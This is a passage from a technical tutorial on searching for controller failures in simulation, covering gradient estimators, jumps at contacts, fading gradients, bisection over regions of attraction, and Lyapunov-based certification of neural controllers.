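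In another of their experiments, without walls, single and double precision produced gradients that pointed in almost the same direction up to 40 steps. The cosine of the angle between them then fell to 0.79 at 80 steps and 0.48 at 320. The gradient's length did not reveal this disagreement, and at 80 steps the objective differed by only about two parts in ten thousand. Repeating one gradient in double precision is therefore a worthwhile check on a long run.

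A very large gradient may also mean that the start is near the boundary between starts that converge and starts that diverge, which is what the tester is looking for. At the point (0.5, 0) on this boundary in the two-state example, the gradient of L_T has length exp(2T), which is 55 at T = 2 and about 5 × 10⁸ at T = 10. The estimates grow steadily as the start approaches such a boundary, whereas in a chaotic loop their size and sign change irregularly. But the steep zone is extremely narrow for long horizons. At T = 10, the gradient inside the region falls to a quarter of its maximum within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the boundary.

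The simplest remedy is a horizon short enough for h exp(λT) to stay within the linear range. If the failure takes longer to develop, the tester can increase h and average over many random directions, which is the Gaussian smoothing estimate. Its error has a limit that does not depend on the derivatives. If all outcomes lie in a range of width B, each term q(u)u is at most B|u|/h long, so the typical error with N directions is at most

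(B/h) √(n/N).

For B = 1, n = 2, h = 0.05 and 100 directions, this is 2.8. The slope of the averaged objective along any direction is at most 0.4B/h, which is 8 here. Suh and colleagues prove a similar bound for noise that enters at every time step. Their variance bound grows linearly with the horizon, while the variance of exact derivatives can grow exponentially.

Averaging helps only if the averaged objective still has a slope. If the outcomes around every start have the same distribution, their average is the same everywhere, and following the gradient works no better than picking starts at random.

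### Jumps at contacts, limits and resets

A tiny change in the throw decides whether a ball aimed at the top edge of a wall clears it or bounces back. Resets have the same effect, for example when a watchdog switches to a backup controller once the angle exceeds a threshold. A motor's torque limit only puts a corner in the response, because the clipped torque is a continuous function of the command. But if the motor's protection shuts it off at the limit, the outcome can jump.

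If the outcome jumps by J between x and x + hu, the slope q(u) is about J/h. Halving h doubles the estimate as long as the jump still lies between the two points, because the difference between the outcomes stays about the same. Once h is so small that both runs fall on the same side of the jump, the estimate drops to the ordinary slope there. The outcome has no derivative at the jump, so neither value estimates one.

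Gaussian smoothing gives the search a slope even there. If an objective is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0, its smoothed version rises gradually from 0 to 1, with the slope

exp(−x²/(2h²)) / (h√(2π)).

With h = 0.1, the slope at x = −0.05 is 3.5. The input crosses the jump in 31% of the perturbed runs, and 12 directions are enough for a typical error of about 50%. At x = −0.3, only 0.13% of runs cross the jump, so a batch of 50 directions almost always gives a slope estimate of zero. Smoothing therefore extends the influence of a jump by only two or three times h.

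**Why back-propagation misses it.** A simulator that tests for contact runs one branch of the program if the ball hits the wall and another if it doesn't. Back-propagation differentiates only the branch that ran, so the derivative leaves out how the input determines which branch runs. In the example, the derivative is zero in both branches, so averaging it over a million perturbed runs still gives zero. The observed variance is also zero, which makes the wrong answer look very reliable.

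Finite differences with h = 10⁻⁶ have almost the same defect, because the runs they compare almost never fall on opposite sides of the jump. A zeroth-order estimate handles jumps better only if its runs are far enough apart to fall on both sides. An h that suits a smooth, almost noise-free simulator can therefore be far too small at contacts.

*Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) describes such estimates as unbiased for a smooth approximation of the objective but biased for the original. For a smooth objective, the bias in the gradient is about h²/2 times the gradient of the summed second derivatives, so halving h reduces it to a quarter. Averaging reduces narrow peaks the most. With h = 0.1, a peak of failures 0.01 wide contributes at most 4% of its height to the average in one dimension, so a broad peak of harmless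 runs elsewhere can look worse.

Averaging over perturbed runs favours solutions that tolerate small errors, which someone designing a controller may want. A tester wants the worst single run, so they should use the average only to choose the search direction. Each perturbed run is also a real simulation run, so if one starts in the allowed set and violates the requirement, it is a counterexample, and the search can stop before computing the gradient. Jumps are therefore harmful mainly when they lead from one acceptable outcome to another.

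Softening the contact inside the simulator also removes jumps, but it changes the plant under test. Shu and colleagues describe methods that keep hard contact in the forward run and take derivatives from a softer or simpler model. In 2025, for example, Song and colleagues trained a four-legged robot's controller with derivatives from a model that treats the robot as a single rigid body, and then used the controller on the real robot. The vector these methods produce need not be the gradient of any objective, but a tester can still use it to propose starting points, as long as the tester evaluates them in the original simulator.

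### First-order against zeroth-order estimates

Suh and colleagues compared first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates fairly by using the same averaged objective for both. The first-order estimate is the mean of exact derivatives at randomly perturbed inputs. Their zeroth-order estimate equals one-sided Gaussian smoothing when the perturbation acts directly on the search variable.

They optimised throws, forces and controllers, and did not search for failures, but the obstacles are the same:

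| Task | First-order estimate | Zeroth-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| throw a ball as far as possible past a wall | stopped in a flat region | found the best throw |
| hit a pivoting bar to transfer momentum | moved past the edge, so that the ball missed | stayed in the safe region |
| push a block through a soft spring | better | worse |
| push a block through a spring 100 times stiffer | worse | better |
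| move a box by friction | faster at first, then lost contact | succeeded |
| return balls with a paddle, 21 controller parameters | missed many balls | succeeded |

The paddle simulation computed the exact time of impact, so its derivatives correctly included the effect of hitting a ball slightly earlier or later. However, they omitted the difference between hitting the ball and missing it.

Many simulators replace a jump with a steep ramp, for instance to model friction. The first-order estimate is then correct on average, but it can be far off with a limited number of runs. Suppose the objective rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001 and the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1. At the centre of the ramp, the averaged objective has a slope of 4. Only 0.4% of the perturbed inputs land on the ramp, where the derivative is 1,000, and everywhere else it is zero. With 100 runs, there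 is a 67% chance that none lands on the ramp, and the estimate and its observed variance are then both zero. If exactly one does, the estimate is 10. Suh and colleagues call this problem empirical bias.

It defeats an obvious way of combining the two estimates. Earlier work used

ĝ = α ĝ₁ + (1 − α) ĝ₀, with α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁),

where ĝ₁ is the first-order estimate, ĝ₀ is the zeroth-order estimate, and v₁ and v₀ are their observed variances. This gives the smallest variance if the two are independent and the variances are accurate. On the ramp, v₁ is usually zero, so α is 1 and the combined estimate is zero as well.

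Suh and colleagues therefore limit α. They choose an acceptable error γ, and compute a bound ε on the error of ĝ₀ that holds with a chosen probability. They then require

ε + α |ĝ₁ − ĝ₀| ≤ γ.

If ĝ₀ = 4, ĝ₁ = 0, γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, then α, the weight on ĝ₁, can be at most 0.125, and at that value the combined estimate is 3.5. If ε alone exceeds γ, the method sets α to zero. In the experiments, the combined estimate mostly matched the better of the two estimates and was slightly faster than the zeroth-order estimate on the friction and paddle tasks.

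Four years later, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026). They confirmed that derivatives fail at jumps but found the combined estimator hard to use. They had to tune γ for each task, and its values ranged from 0.005 to 10⁸. With ten samples, ε was so large that α fell to zero and the method discarded useful derivatives. In the task with the stiff spring, they had expected the difficulty to be bias but concluded that it was variance.

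Their replacement checks whether the derivatives vary enough to explain the outcomes. For a quadratic objective with Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation h, the variance v of the derivatives satisfies

v = 2 Var(L)/h² − 2|ḡ|²,

where ḡ is the mean derivative. Onoda and colleagues multiply the first term on the right by 0.7 to allow for other shapes, and add a margin for sampling error to v. If v is still smaller than the right-hand side, they use only the zeroth-order estimate. In a batch that misses the ramp, v and ḡ are zero, but about half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the right-hand side is 35 and the test detects the problem. One setting worked for all the tasks. The test can't detect a jump that no run crosses, because then the outcomes do not vary either.

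On three standard control tasks, they found such a test unnecessary. They made the ground contact ten times stiffer for a four-legged robot and fifty times stiffer for a hopping one. Weighting by variance separately at each time step gave the best results on both, and Suh and colleagues' extra constraint did not improve on ordinary variance weighting even after tuning. Jumps seem to matter less in these tasks than in examples designed around a jump, but the comparison concerns training averages, while a tester may be looking for the one starting state from which the robot trips over an edge.

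In *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) kept exact derivatives and instead shortened the horizon to stop before the contact. Their bound on the gap between first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates contains the factor Bᴴ⁻¹, where B limits how strongly one step can amplify a change and H is the number of steps. With B = 1.1, the factor is 19 for 32 steps and 170 million for 200. In a test with a ball and a wall, the gap stayed small until the ball hit the wall, then grew.

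Their training method adjusts H to keep the contact derivatives below a threshold. A second network, called a critic, estimates the reward that would follow after the cut. Across five simulated walking tasks, the method earned 40% more reward than PPO, a widely used method that doesn't differentiate the simulator. On a four-legged robot, it earned more reward even when PPO had 100 times as many samples. All the tasks used one simulator with soft contact, so the results provide little evidence about hard contact. They do show that exact derivatives can be very useful over short, smooth stretches.

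Soft Actor-Critic, which trained the pendulum controller of Havens and colleagues, also trains a critic that estimates future reward. A tester could shorten the simulation run and add the critic's estimate of the reward after the run ends. But the critic learned from states visited in training, so it is probably least reliable in the unusual states that a stability test is meant to explore.

When the search is over a starting state with only a few coordinates, combining estimators is rarely worth the effort. The tester can use finite differences and switch to smoothing with a larger h where halving h reveals a jump. Exact derivatives become more attractive when the disturbance has hundreds of coordinates, but the tester should still occasionally compare them with a zeroth-order estimate at an h large enough to reach nearby contacts.

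### When every nearby run converges

In a strongly stable loop, trajectories from different starts converge. In the two-state example, the gradient inside the region of attraction shrinks in proportion to exp(−2T), a factor of 2 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 10, which is below common integrator tolerances. At (0.4, 0.2) the first entry of the gradient is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so moving the start by 0.01 in the first coordinate changes the outcome by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

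If the outcome has an error of up to 10⁻⁹, no perturbation size works well. The earlier formula for forward differences gives h = 0.10, but the boundary of the region of attraction is only 0.09 away in that direction, so the perturbed run would diverge and the formula's assumption about curvature would no longer hold.

The tester can recognise this problem by plotting ln L_t against time for a single run. This takes no extra simulation because a run to T contains all the shorter runs. A straight falling line means that each additional second divides the objective by the same factor. In the two-state example, the slope soon approaches −2.

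**The logarithm of the objective** turns that factor into a constant that disappears from the gradient:

ln L_T(x) = ln |x|² − 2T − ln(1 − (1 − c) x'Mx), with c = exp(−2T).

The gradient at (0.4, 0.2) is now (14.0, 3.3) for any long horizon. Its direction and the locations of the maxima haven't changed, because the logarithm always increases with its argument.

However, the logarithm can't restore digits that the simulator has lost. At T = 10 the objective is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, so an error of 10⁻⁹ changes its logarithm by more than 0.5. The tester therefore also has to tighten the integrator's absolute tolerance. This doesn't help if the loop never settles completely. A controller that steers a pendulum by camera can't correct an angle too small to change a pixel, so every good run may end with a tiny wobble, which the logarithm would magnify. Using ln(L_T + η), with η near the size of these residual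 movements, avoids both this problem and the logarithm of zero.

**A shorter horizon** is usually more effective, and Havens and colleagues note that it also smooths the objective. In the two-state example, the gradient at T = 2 is about eight million times larger than at T = 10, but the two directions are within a quarter of a degree of each other. Using only a short horizon can give the wrong region of attraction, so the tester should search with a short T and then rerun the worst starting states to the full horizon. If their ranking changes, the search can continue from them with a somewhat longer T.

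**Peak values** don't shrink to zero as the run gets longer, because nothing after the peak can lower it. The robustness value of an "always" requirement also has this property. For stability, the tester can maximise the largest value of |x(t)|² during the run. This works for loops that overshoot before settling, but in the two-state example the norm falls from the start, so the peak is |x(0)|². Its gradient points away from the origin and contains no information about the controller. The tester can fix this by leaving the first part of the run out of the maximum.

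The time integral of |x(t)|² is a compromise, since it includes the whole run and the late, settled part adds almost nothing. For an infinite horizon in the two-state example it equals

−|x|² ln(1 − x'Mx) / (2 x'Mx),

which grows without limit at the boundary.

| Objective at (0.4, 0.2) | Gradient | Angle from the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| L_T, T = 10 | (1.8 × 10⁻⁸, 0.4 × 10⁻⁸) | 13° |
| ln L_T, T = 10 | (14.0, 3.3) | 13° |
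| L_T, T = 2 | (0.148, 0.035) | 13° |
| L_T, T = 0.5 | (0.97, 0.32) | 18° |
| peak of \|x\|² from t = 0 | (0.80, 0.40) | 27° |
| integral of \|x\|² | (1.35, 0.42) | 17° |

A normalised update uses only the gradient's direction, so it also avoids the problem of small gradients, but it takes a full step even when the gradient is pure noise.

Objectives that measure only contact are flat for a different reason, since their gradient is zero until the objects touch. When Shu and colleagues used the energy stored in contact with a wall as the objective, the gradient was zero for 5 of 60 launch velocities. A robustness value based on the smallest distance to the wall helps in these cases, but taking a logarithm or shortening the horizon does not.

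### Runs that overflow or stop early

A diverging simulation may return infinity or NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result. Infinity minus infinity is NaN, and one NaN in an average makes the entire gradient NaN. The comparison L > δ is false when L is NaN, so a program that reports a failure only when L > δ will pass the run. The tester should check for non-finite values first and keep the input that produced them.

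If the start was in the allowed set, the run is a candidate counterexample, and the search can stop to check whether the plant or only the integrator diverged. The search needs a finite score if it has to continue, for example because the perturbed start was just outside the allowed set. One option is to end every run when |x|² first exceeds a limit R², at time τ, and score it as

R² (2 − τ/T).

A run that reaches the limit R exactly at the horizon scores R², which equals its ordinary objective, and earlier failures score higher. R must be large enough that no run recovers after exceeding it; otherwise the score itself will introduce a jump.

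This score also has a useful slope among failed runs. In the two-state example, moving the start from (0.55, 0) to (0.6, 0) shortens the time to infinity from 0.88 to 0.59 seconds. Giving all failures the same large score would discard that information and create a jump at the boundary, where the slopes would depend mainly on the score chosen.

Simulators built for reinforcement learning often end a run as soon as the robot falls. The last recorded state then belongs to a different time in each run, so it is misleading to compare it with the state at T in a complete run. Integrals are even more misleading, because a robot that falls after one second accumulates distance for only that second, while one that wobbles safely for ten seconds may accumulate more. The gradient can then point away from the failure. The score based on τ corrects this if the tester uses the time of the fall. With an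 integral, the tester can hold the last distance constant until T.

Motion planning methods handle failed runs in the opposite way. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Functional Gradients for Smooth Trajectory Optimization*, look for collision-free robot movements by averaging random perturbations, each weighted by the exponential of its score. They score an infeasible movement as minus infinity, so its weight is zero. In a stability test, this would discard the most informative runs and steer the search towards safe starts. Zero weight is appropriate only for runs that give no information about the loop, such as those interrupted by a full disk or a lost connection. If the gradient uses finite differences, the tester should repeat such a run rather than omit it, because the estimate would otherwise lose a whole coordinate.

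## Searching for a starting state that the controller cannot recover from

A tester who has an objective, a gradient estimator and a perturbation size can start the search. Havens and colleagues look for the largest set of a given shape in which every start passes the finite-horizon stability test. Their method tries to break sets of different sizes:

1. Choose a shape, for example a ball around the equilibrium, and a first radius r.
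2. Pick a random start in the set and estimate the gradient of L_T there with forward differences, which takes n + 1 runs for n state variables.
3. Use the gradient to move to a new start in the set, and estimate the gradient again. Continue until a run from the set ends with L_T above the tolerance δ, or until L_T stops rising.
4. If no run has exceeded δ, search again from other random starts.
5. Reject the radius if a run exceeded δ, and accept it otherwise. The next radius lies halfway between the largest accepted and the smallest rejected one.

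### The shape of the set

The set consists of all starting states ξ with |Cξ| ≤ r, where C is an invertible matrix that the tester chooses beforehand. If C is the identity, the set is a ball. Other choices of C can stretch or tilt it into an ellipsoid. Havens and colleagues also measure the size of Cξ by the sum of its absolute entries, which gives a diamond, or by the largest absolute entry, which gives a box.

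In the two-state example, the region of attraction is an ellipse with an area of 1.57, and the largest circle inside it has an area of 0.79. With C = diag(2, 1), the set can fill the whole ellipse, while the largest diamond and the largest box with that C each have an area of 1. The shape matters more when there are more states. If a six-dimensional ellipsoid is twice as long in five directions as in the sixth, the largest ball inside it covers only 1/32 of its volume.

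Havens and colleagues list the fixed shape as a weakness of the method, because they know of no general way to optimise over all ellipsoids that works in many dimensions. They suggest that even trying random matrices C can improve greatly on the ball. Each matrix needs its own bisection, so a good first guess saves many runs. If a linear approximation of the loop is available, a good first guess is a C that satisfies C'C = P, where x'Px is a quadratic Lyapunov function for the approximation.

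### Two ways to move the start

**The projected step** moves a distance along the gradient g and then returns to the nearest point of the set:

ξ(new) = Π(ξ + αg),

where Π is the projection and α the step size. For a ball, projecting means shrinking any vector longer than r to length r.

The same step solves a small optimisation problem. The projection minimises |z − ξ − αg|² over all z in the set. Expanding the square and dropping constants shows that it maximises

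g·(z − ξ) − |z − ξ|²/(2α).

The first term is the rise that the gradient predicts, and the second is a penalty for moving far.

**The closed-form step** drops the penalty, which amounts to letting α grow without limit. It then remains to maximise g·z over the set. Write y = Cz and b = (C')⁻¹g, so that g·z = b·y. Among all vectors y of length at most r, the one that points along b gives the largest product. The new start is therefore

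ξ(new) = r (C'C)⁻¹g / |(C')⁻¹g|,

which for a ball is simply r g/|g|. It always lies on the boundary.

For a box, every entry of y becomes r or −r, with the sign of the matching entry of b, as in the sign update used to attack image classifiers. For a diamond, only the entry where b is largest in absolute value becomes r or −r, and the others become zero. Both updates land only on corners and can miss a bad start in the middle of a side, so anyone using them should also test some starts along the sides before accepting a radius. Havens and colleagues found much larger regions for the pendulum with these shapes, especially the diamond, after searching for good scaling parameters.

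The search can be limited to the boundary of the ball if the loop runs in continuous time, its velocity depends smoothly on the state alone, and no run goes to infinity before time T. Two different starts then never reach the same state at time T, so the loop carries the ball to a new region whose boundary comes from the boundary of the ball. The point of this region farthest from the equilibrium lies on the region's boundary, so the worst start lies on the boundary of the ball. This argument can fail for a controller that has memory or holds its torque between samples, because two runs may then merge. In that case, random starts inside the ball are a partial safeguard.

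### Why the horizon affects one step more than the other

The length of the gradient cancels in the closed-form step, so only its direction matters. In a stable loop, a longer horizon shrinks the gradient but often barely changes its direction, so the closed-form step gives nearly the same new start. The projected step shrinks with the gradient unless the tester raises α.

In the two-state example, take r = 0.45, the start (0.3, 0.3) and α = 1:

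| Horizon T | Projected step leads to | Closed-form step leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.327, 0.309) | (0.389, 0.226) |
| 10 | (0.3, 0.3), after a move of 6 × 10⁻⁹ | (0.390, 0.224) |

At T = 10, the search would need about four million updates with the projected step just to reach the circle. Multiplying α by nearly nine million would restore the first move, but the tester would have to find that factor by trial and error.

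Havens and colleagues compared the two steps on a pendulum controlled by a network that receives the state directly. They chose an ellipse that barely overlapped the unstable states, began both methods from the same point, and measured the distance to the nearest unstable starting state. The closed-form step converged at about the same rate for every horizon T and was generally faster. The number of updates the projected step needed grew rapidly with T. They attribute this increase to the shrinking gradient, as in the two-state example.

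The closed-form step still needs a gradient that points in the right direction. If neighbouring runs differ by less than the integrator's error, as they can at T = 10, the step jumps to an almost random point on the boundary.

The closed-form step is much like a method from the 1990s. Tierno (1996), in *A computational approach to nonlinear system analysis*, extended a standard robustness analysis of linear systems to nonlinear ones. *Numerically Efficient Robustness Analysis of Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems* (1995) describes an algorithm for noise and uncertain parameters that resembles the power method and does not rely on descent, with two flight control examples. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it, until the vector points in the direction that the matrix amplifies most. If a linear loop turns the start x into Ax at time T, the gradient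 of |Ax|² is 2A'Ax, so the closed-form step on a ball is one round of the power method for A'A.

A step of unlimited length can overshoot. If L_T is convex, meaning that its graph never falls below its tangent planes, the closed-form step cannot lower it. The two-state objective is convex inside the region of attraction, but the objective of a network-controlled loop might not be. When a closed-form step lowers the objective, the tester can go back and take a projected step with a moderate α instead.

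### Radius 0.45, step by step

With T = 2 and δ = 0.01, exact gradients and the closed-form step give these starts:

| Updates | Start | Objective L_T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.300, 0.300) | 0.0059 |
| 1 | (0.389, 0.226) | 0.0104 |
| 2 | (0.433, 0.121) | 0.0149 |
| 3 | (0.447, 0.054) | 0.0174 |
| 4 | (0.449, 0.022) | 0.0180 |
| limit | (0.450, 0) | 0.0181 |

The starting states turn towards the first axis, where the circle comes closest to the edge of the region of attraction. Near the end, each update reduces the ratio of the second coordinate to the first to about 40% of its previous value. With a very long horizon, each update would reduce it to 39%.

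The tester can reject the radius after the first update, because the objective of 0.0104 exceeds the tolerance. This takes four runs, three for the gradient at (0.3, 0.3) and one for the new start. Forward differences with h = 0.01 lead to (0.392, 0.220) instead, where the objective is 0.0107 and also exceeds the tolerance. The projected step with α = 1 would need six updates, or 19 runs.

The true radius is 0.5, so this rejection is a false alarm caused by the short horizon. A five-second run from (0.45, 0) gives an objective of only 0.00005.

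Restarts are necessary even in this simple example. Suppose the search begins at (0, 0.45). The exact gradient there points straight outwards, so the closed-form step returns the same point. The objective at that point is 0.0046, and the tester would accept the radius. Central differences have the same problem, because moving left or right by h gives the same outcome. Forward differences with h = 0.01 do escape because of their curvature error, but they need nine updates to find a violation. A random start almost never lies exactly on the axis, but a search that starts close to it also moves away slowly.

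Loops with several separate peaks need more restarts. If a fifth of all random starts lead to the worst peak, five searches will all miss it 33% of the time, and twenty will all miss it 1% of the time. The tester does not know this fraction in advance, but can record how many different peaks the searches reach and add starts as long as new peaks appear.

### Counting the runs for a full bisection

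Suppose the tester allows ten updates per search and five random starts per radius. With two state variables, each update takes three runs, so a search takes up to 10 × 3 + 1 = 31 runs, including one to evaluate the final start. Accepting a radius therefore takes 5 × 31 = 155 runs. Rejecting one can take far fewer, because the search stops at the first violation.

If the bisection begins between 0 and 0.9, it tries these radii:

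| Radius | Result | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.450 | rejected | 4 |
| 0.225 | accepted | 155 |
| 0.338 | accepted | 155 |
| 0.394 | accepted | 155 |
| 0.422 | rejected | 10 |
| 0.408 | accepted | 155 |
| 0.415 | accepted | 155 |

The counts for the two rejected radii assume that the first search starts on the diagonal. The bisection takes 789 runs in total, compared with 1,085 without early stopping. Its result of 0.415 is close to the exact limit of 0.417 for this horizon and tolerance. At ten seconds per run, which is plausible when every step requires a rendered image, 789 runs take a little over two hours on one processor. The five searches for each radius are independent, so they can run in parallel.

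With the same settings, a plant with six states needs 355 runs for each accepted radius. Most of the runs are used on radii that are accepted, so it helps to choose the first bracket from a few single runs. The tester can also start one of the searches at the next radius from the worst direction found so far.

Bisection relies on the fact that a smaller set cannot contain a worse start than a larger set that includes it. This holds for the true maximum but not for the largest value that an imperfect search finds. If the searches miss the violation at 0.45, the final answer will be at least 0.45 however thorough the later searches are, because the bisection never returns to smaller radii. Rejections don't have this problem, since each one rests on an actual run. It is therefore sensible to search the final radius again with many more starts and, if this finds a violation, to resume the bisection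 below it.

### When random starts are enough

A simpler alternative is to simulate many random starting states and see which ones converge. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) does this with three model-based controllers for a two-wheeled robot that balances like an inverted pendulum. It estimates a small inner region analytically, and each simulation can stop when it enters that region. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) begins with a large set and simulates trajectories to find a starting state and a reference value for which the state leaves the operating region.

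Whether gradients improve on this depends on how rare the failures are. The two-state example extends to n states with M = diag(4, 1, …, 1), which keeps the same worst direction. On the sphere of radius 0.45, with T = 2 and δ = 0.01, the comparison is:

| States | Share of starts on the sphere that fail | Random runs until the first failure, on average | Runs with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 3 | 4 |
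| 6 | 1.6% | 64 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 900,000 | 85 |

The gradient search begins at a starting state whose first coordinate has its typical size, r/√n. With two state variables, random sampling works slightly better than the gradient search. With twenty, the failures occupy so little of the sphere that random sampling has almost no chance of finding one, while the gradient search finds one in only four updates.

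This example favors the gradient search because L_T has no poor local maximum on the sphere. On a plant with two or three states, a tester loses little by using some of the simulation runs for random starts, which also show whether the failures form one region or several. As the number of states grows, most of the runs should go to the gradient search.

### The experiments of 2022

Havens and colleagues used the closed-form step with forward differences in all their main experiments, even where exact gradients were available. The plants range from a two-state pendulum to an artificial system with a thousand states.

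**The pendulum with state measurements** allows a comparison with a proof. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) trained a network with two layers of 32 neurons to balance a rod of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m with a motor limited to 0.7 Nm. Their proof encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. For example, when a neuron's input v is between −0.1 and 0.1, its output tanh(v) lies between 0.997v and v. With such bounds, the requirement that x'Px falls at every step becomes a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers can handle. The solver looks for a matrix P that makes the ellipse x'Px ≤ 1 large, and every start in this ellipse is certain to converge.

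The ellipse must fit inside the states for which the bounds hold. Yin and colleagues assumed that the angle stays within 0.73 radians (42°), although the motor could hold the rod still at up to about 72°. They also assumed that no first-layer neuron receives an input larger than 0.1, so the proof covers only states where the first layer behaves almost linearly. Wider bounds would admit more states, but they would also describe the network less precisely, which can make the inequality unsolvable.

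With the same network and plant, the gradient search produced a ball and an ellipse that both contained the proven ellipse and had several times its volume. Havens and colleagues expected this because their runs simulate the network and pendulum themselves instead of using bounds on them. The larger sets are not proven, but together the two results show that starts inside the proven ellipse are safe and starts whose runs diverge are unsafe. Those in between are undecided until someone simulates or certifies them.

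**The pendulum seen by a camera** has the same plant parameters and motor limit. Its true region of attraction and the estimates of it were similar to those for the network with state measurements. Each gradient still takes three runs, even though the observation contains 42,336 numbers. The matrix inequality method does not apply because it has no equations for the camera.

This experiment tests every picture that the rod produces as it moves, but not a change in lighting, a passing shadow or a dirty lens. Havens and colleagues assume a nearly static scene in which the state alone determines the picture. They point out that searching over the pixels would take far too many runs.

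**The cart-pole** has four states with one link and six with two. Havens and colleagues report these radii for the largest accepted balls:

| Plant | Network receives the state | Network receives images |
|---|---|---|
| one link | 0.181 | 0.283 |
| two links | 0.034 | 0.077 |

With one link, the ball for the image controller has about six times the volume of the other controller's ball, and with two links about 135 times. This does not show that images make a controller more stable, because the two networks differ in structure and training, and each volume comes from a single trained network. With one link, the true regions also had visibly different shapes, so a ball may fit one of them better.

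Both balls with one link contain some unstable starts, possibly because the finite-horizon test failed to detect the instability or because the search stopped at a local maximum. If such a start exceeds δ when run to the original horizon, the search missed it; if it passes, the test's horizon was too short.

The radii for two links are even harder to judge, because a six-dimensional region cannot be plotted and compared in the same way. Havens and colleagues consider them reasonable because this plant has fewer motors than joints and is very sensitive to small changes in the starting state. They give no separate tolerance for this plant. If they again used δ = 0.1, which allows a final distance of 0.32, a run could end about nine times as far from the equilibrium as the radius of 0.034 and still pass. Showing that runs from these starting states settle would require a much smaller tolerance.

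**Cubic systems** test how well the method scales to many states. They have the same equation as the two-state example, but with a random positive definite matrix M. The largest ball inside the region of attraction has radius r* = 1/√λ, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of M, so the error of every estimate is known. Havens and colleagues tried eight sizes from 2 to 1,000 states, with ten random systems for each size up to 500 and one system with 1,000, which took less than four hours on a laptop. Sum-of-squares methods, which search for polynomial Lyapunov functions and prove them correct, have difficulty with this system above ten states.

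The accuracy of the estimates changed little with the number of states. The estimates were slightly too large, probably because the search missed the worst direction. According to the exact solution, if the search settles on a direction in which x'Mx/|x|² equals some value ν below λ, it accepts radii up to almost 1/√ν at a long horizon, so a ν that is 2% below λ makes the radius about 1% too large. Random matrices with many states often have several eigenvalues close to the largest, and the search can end up between their directions after a limited number of updates. The error stays small because such a direction is almost as bad as the worst one.

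The cubic system is also easy to search. Its objective is convex inside the region of attraction and has no poor local maximum on a sphere, so the search gets stuck only if it starts exactly at a balanced point. The experiment shows that 1,001 runs per gradient are practical when each run is fast, but it doesn't show that the search would find the worst starting state if the objective had many peaks. A walking robot with 30 states could have such an objective, and so could be harder to search than the cubic system with 1,000.

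### From complete runs to single steps

Later work has kept the gradient attack and the bisection but changed the objective. The search now looks for a state x where a Lyapunov function V fails to fall over a single time step, or at a single instant in continuous time. This does not require simulating a run to its horizon, so the gradient does not fade as the horizon grows, and back-propagation computes the gradient from the known equations of the plant.

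Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and V together in this way. Gradient attacks find states that violate the condition

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x),

where κ is a small positive constant, and training then changes both networks to remove the violations. Afterwards, a program called α,β-CROWN tries to prove the condition for every state in the set. It computes guaranteed bounds over a box of states and, where these are inconclusive, splits the box into smaller ones. A bisection finds the largest level ρ for which the states with V < ρ pass.

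This addresses the main weakness of the 2022 method, which gave no guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe their result as the first formal neural certificate for a pendulum whose controller does not measure the full state. The controller measures only the angle, and a second network estimates the velocity. But the verifier can use a known formula that relates the state to this measurement, and it would have no usable formula for a rendered image.

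Bin Hu, one of the authors of the 2022 method, also took part in this later work. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use projected gradient steps twice. During the first stage of training, the steps choose states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. Random sampling would rarely find states inside it, because even for the cart-pole the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain. In the second stage, the steps look for violations by maximising the smallest of three numbers:

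- the rate at which V changes along the motion
- V(x) − c₁, which is positive outside a small excluded zone around the equilibrium
- c₂ − V(x), which is positive inside the set to be certified.

The minimum is positive only if V rises at a state that matters for the proof. Li and colleagues found that this second stage needs a controller that already works from almost all starting states, because otherwise violations accumulate faster than training can remove them. Their regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, depending on the plant. Because the controllers were newly trained, these gains reflect better training as well as better analysis.

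Single steps also make disturbances easier to handle. In a search over complete runs, the number of disturbance coordinates grows with the horizon. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, avoid this growth by bounding how much V can rise in one step. If d is the disturbance and e the error to be kept small, they can require

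V(next state) − V(x) ≤ γ²|d|² − |e|².

Summing this inequality over all steps bounds the total squared error by γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the initial value of V. The attack only has to search over one state, one disturbance and the parameters of the model uncertainty, however long the run is. The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a matrix inequality method that Junnarkar and colleagues derived for comparison. They note that the procedure also works with a fixed controller, in which case training adjusts only V and the other parts of the proof. A tester who did not design the controller can therefore use the procedure if the equations of the loop are available.

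A violation of one of these conditions shows only that this particular V does not prove stability. The controller may still be stable. For example, a rod may swing further from upright before it returns, so V can rise briefly even though the run converges. The tester can start a complete run from the violating state, even if the equations only approximate the plant. If the run converges, a better V might still prove stability, but if it ends far from the equilibrium, the tester has a candidate counterexample for the actual loop.

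## Searching for disturbances that break a safety requirement

A disturbance that can change at every time step has far more coordinates than a starting state. If a walking robot has errors in three orientation angles and three speed commands, and all six change every 0.02 seconds, one forward-difference gradient for a ten-second run takes 3,001 runs. A change to one coordinate also lasts only 0.02 seconds, so it barely affects the outcome, and simulator noise can easily hide its effect.

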